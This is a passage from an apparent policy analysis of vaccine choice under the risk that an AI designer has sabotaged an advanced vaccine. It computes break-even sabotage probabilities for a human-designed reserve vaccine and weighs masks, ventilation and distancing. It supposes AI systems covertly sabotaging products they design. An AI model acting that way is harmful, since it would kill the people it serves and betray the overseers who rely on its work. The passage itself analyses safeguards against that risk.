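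Splitting the population between two equally risky vaccines doesn't by itself reduce expected deaths. If each vaccine has a 5 percent chance of being bad, and a bad one kills one in 100 recipients, then 200 million people face 100,000 expected deaths whether they all receive one vaccine or half receive each. If the two risks are independent, splitting lowers the chance of 2 million deaths from 5 percent to 0.25 percent but raises the chance of at least 1 million from 5 percent to almost 10 percent. Expected deaths fall only if doctors notice that one group is faring worse and switch to the other vaccine in time.

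Using a second designer requires another set of trials and factories. When the designers are AI systems, the main objection is that seemingly separate systems may share training methods and data, and therefore flaws. A product that people designed without AI would be a better safeguard than a second AI's product, even if it worked less well.

### Keeping a simpler product in reserve

A simpler vaccine that people designed and understand could be the better choice if its lower efficacy would lead to fewer deaths than the risk of sabotage. Let *M* be the number of people who would die of the disease without a vaccine. The advanced vaccine prevents a share *a* of those deaths if it is genuine, and the simpler one prevents a smaller share *b*. As before, *q* is the probability that the advanced vaccine is sabotaged, and *H* is the net number of deaths if it is. We assume for now that the simpler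 vaccine is safe and that both are ready.

The simpler vaccine saves *bM* people. The advanced one saves (1 − *q*)*aM* − *qH* on average. The simpler one is therefore better when:

*q > (a − b)M / (aM + H)*

The numerator is the number of extra people the advanced vaccine saves if it is genuine. The denominator is the difference in deaths between a genuine advanced vaccine and a sabotaged one. The table assumes that 250,000 people would die without a vaccine and that a genuine advanced vaccine would prevent 95 percent of those deaths.

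| Net deaths if the advanced vaccine is sabotaged (*H*) | Break-even *q* if the simpler vaccine prevents 60 percent | Break-even *q* if it prevents 85 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 20 percent | 6 percent |
| 2 million | 4 percent | 1 percent |
| 20 million | 0.4 percent | 0.1 percent |

If there is no alternative, a regulator should refuse an advanced vaccine that might kill 2 million people only if sabotage is more than about 11 percent likely. If a simpler vaccine that prevents 60 percent of deaths is available, the threshold falls to 4 percent.

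The simpler vaccine can also protect people while testing of the advanced one continues. Castillo and colleagues note that a less effective vaccine now can be better than a more effective one later. If the simpler vaccine provides about 63 percent of the advanced one's benefit (60 / 95), delaying the advanced one by a month leads to about 19,500 deaths instead of 53,000. If a flaw would kill 2 million people and the extra month of testing has an even chance of finding it, waiting saves more lives than it loses when the probability of such a flaw is above about 2 percent, down from 5 percent without the simpler vaccine.

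The simpler vaccine is the worse choice if the suspicion is wrong. In the example with *H* at 2 million, if sabotage is really only 1 percent likely, using the 60 percent vaccine leads to about 65,000 more deaths on average. Human design also doesn't guarantee safety, since people designed both Dengvaxia and the 1976 swine flu vaccine. Companies have little reason to develop a product they expect to be second best, so a government would probably have to pay for it in advance. If work on the simpler vaccine starts only after people begin to distrust the advanced one, many of the people the simpler vaccine could have saved will die before it is ready.

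### Slowing the epidemic

Masks, ventilation and distancing reduce daily deaths during testing, which makes waiting less harmful. If they halve the deaths from a month's delay, from 53,000 to 26,500, the break-even probability in the example above also roughly halves, from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. They also protect people whether or not the vaccine's designer can be trusted.

Small reductions in transmission can have a large effect because infections multiply. If each infected person infects 1.5 others and each round takes five days, new infections are about 11 times as high after 30 days. If better ventilation and masks cut transmission by a fifth, to 1.2 others, new infections are only about three times as high. But deaths follow infections by several weeks, so the measures have to begin well before the regulator decides to wait.

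Distancing can be very expensive. Castillo and colleagues used an International Monetary Fund estimate that the world lost an average of $500 billion in output a month in 2020 and 2021. Part of that loss came from restrictions and from people avoiding one another. School closures also harm children who face little danger from the disease. Better ventilation interferes much less with ordinary life, but governments would have to install most of it before an epidemic. People may also tire of restrictions, in which case many infections are only postponed, though this still saves lives if a good vaccine arrives in the meantime.

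If slowing the virus halves infections, a vaccine trial takes about twice as long to collect its cases or needs twice as many volunteers. Slowing the virus can also change who should be vaccinated first. Bubar and colleagues found that with a vaccine that blocks transmission, vaccinating people over 60 first prevented the most deaths when each infected person infected at least 1.3 others. At 1.2 or fewer, vaccinating adults aged 20 to 49 first prevented more deaths, although the difference was often small. Younger adults have less to gain personally, which makes it harder to justify giving them an uncertain vaccine first.
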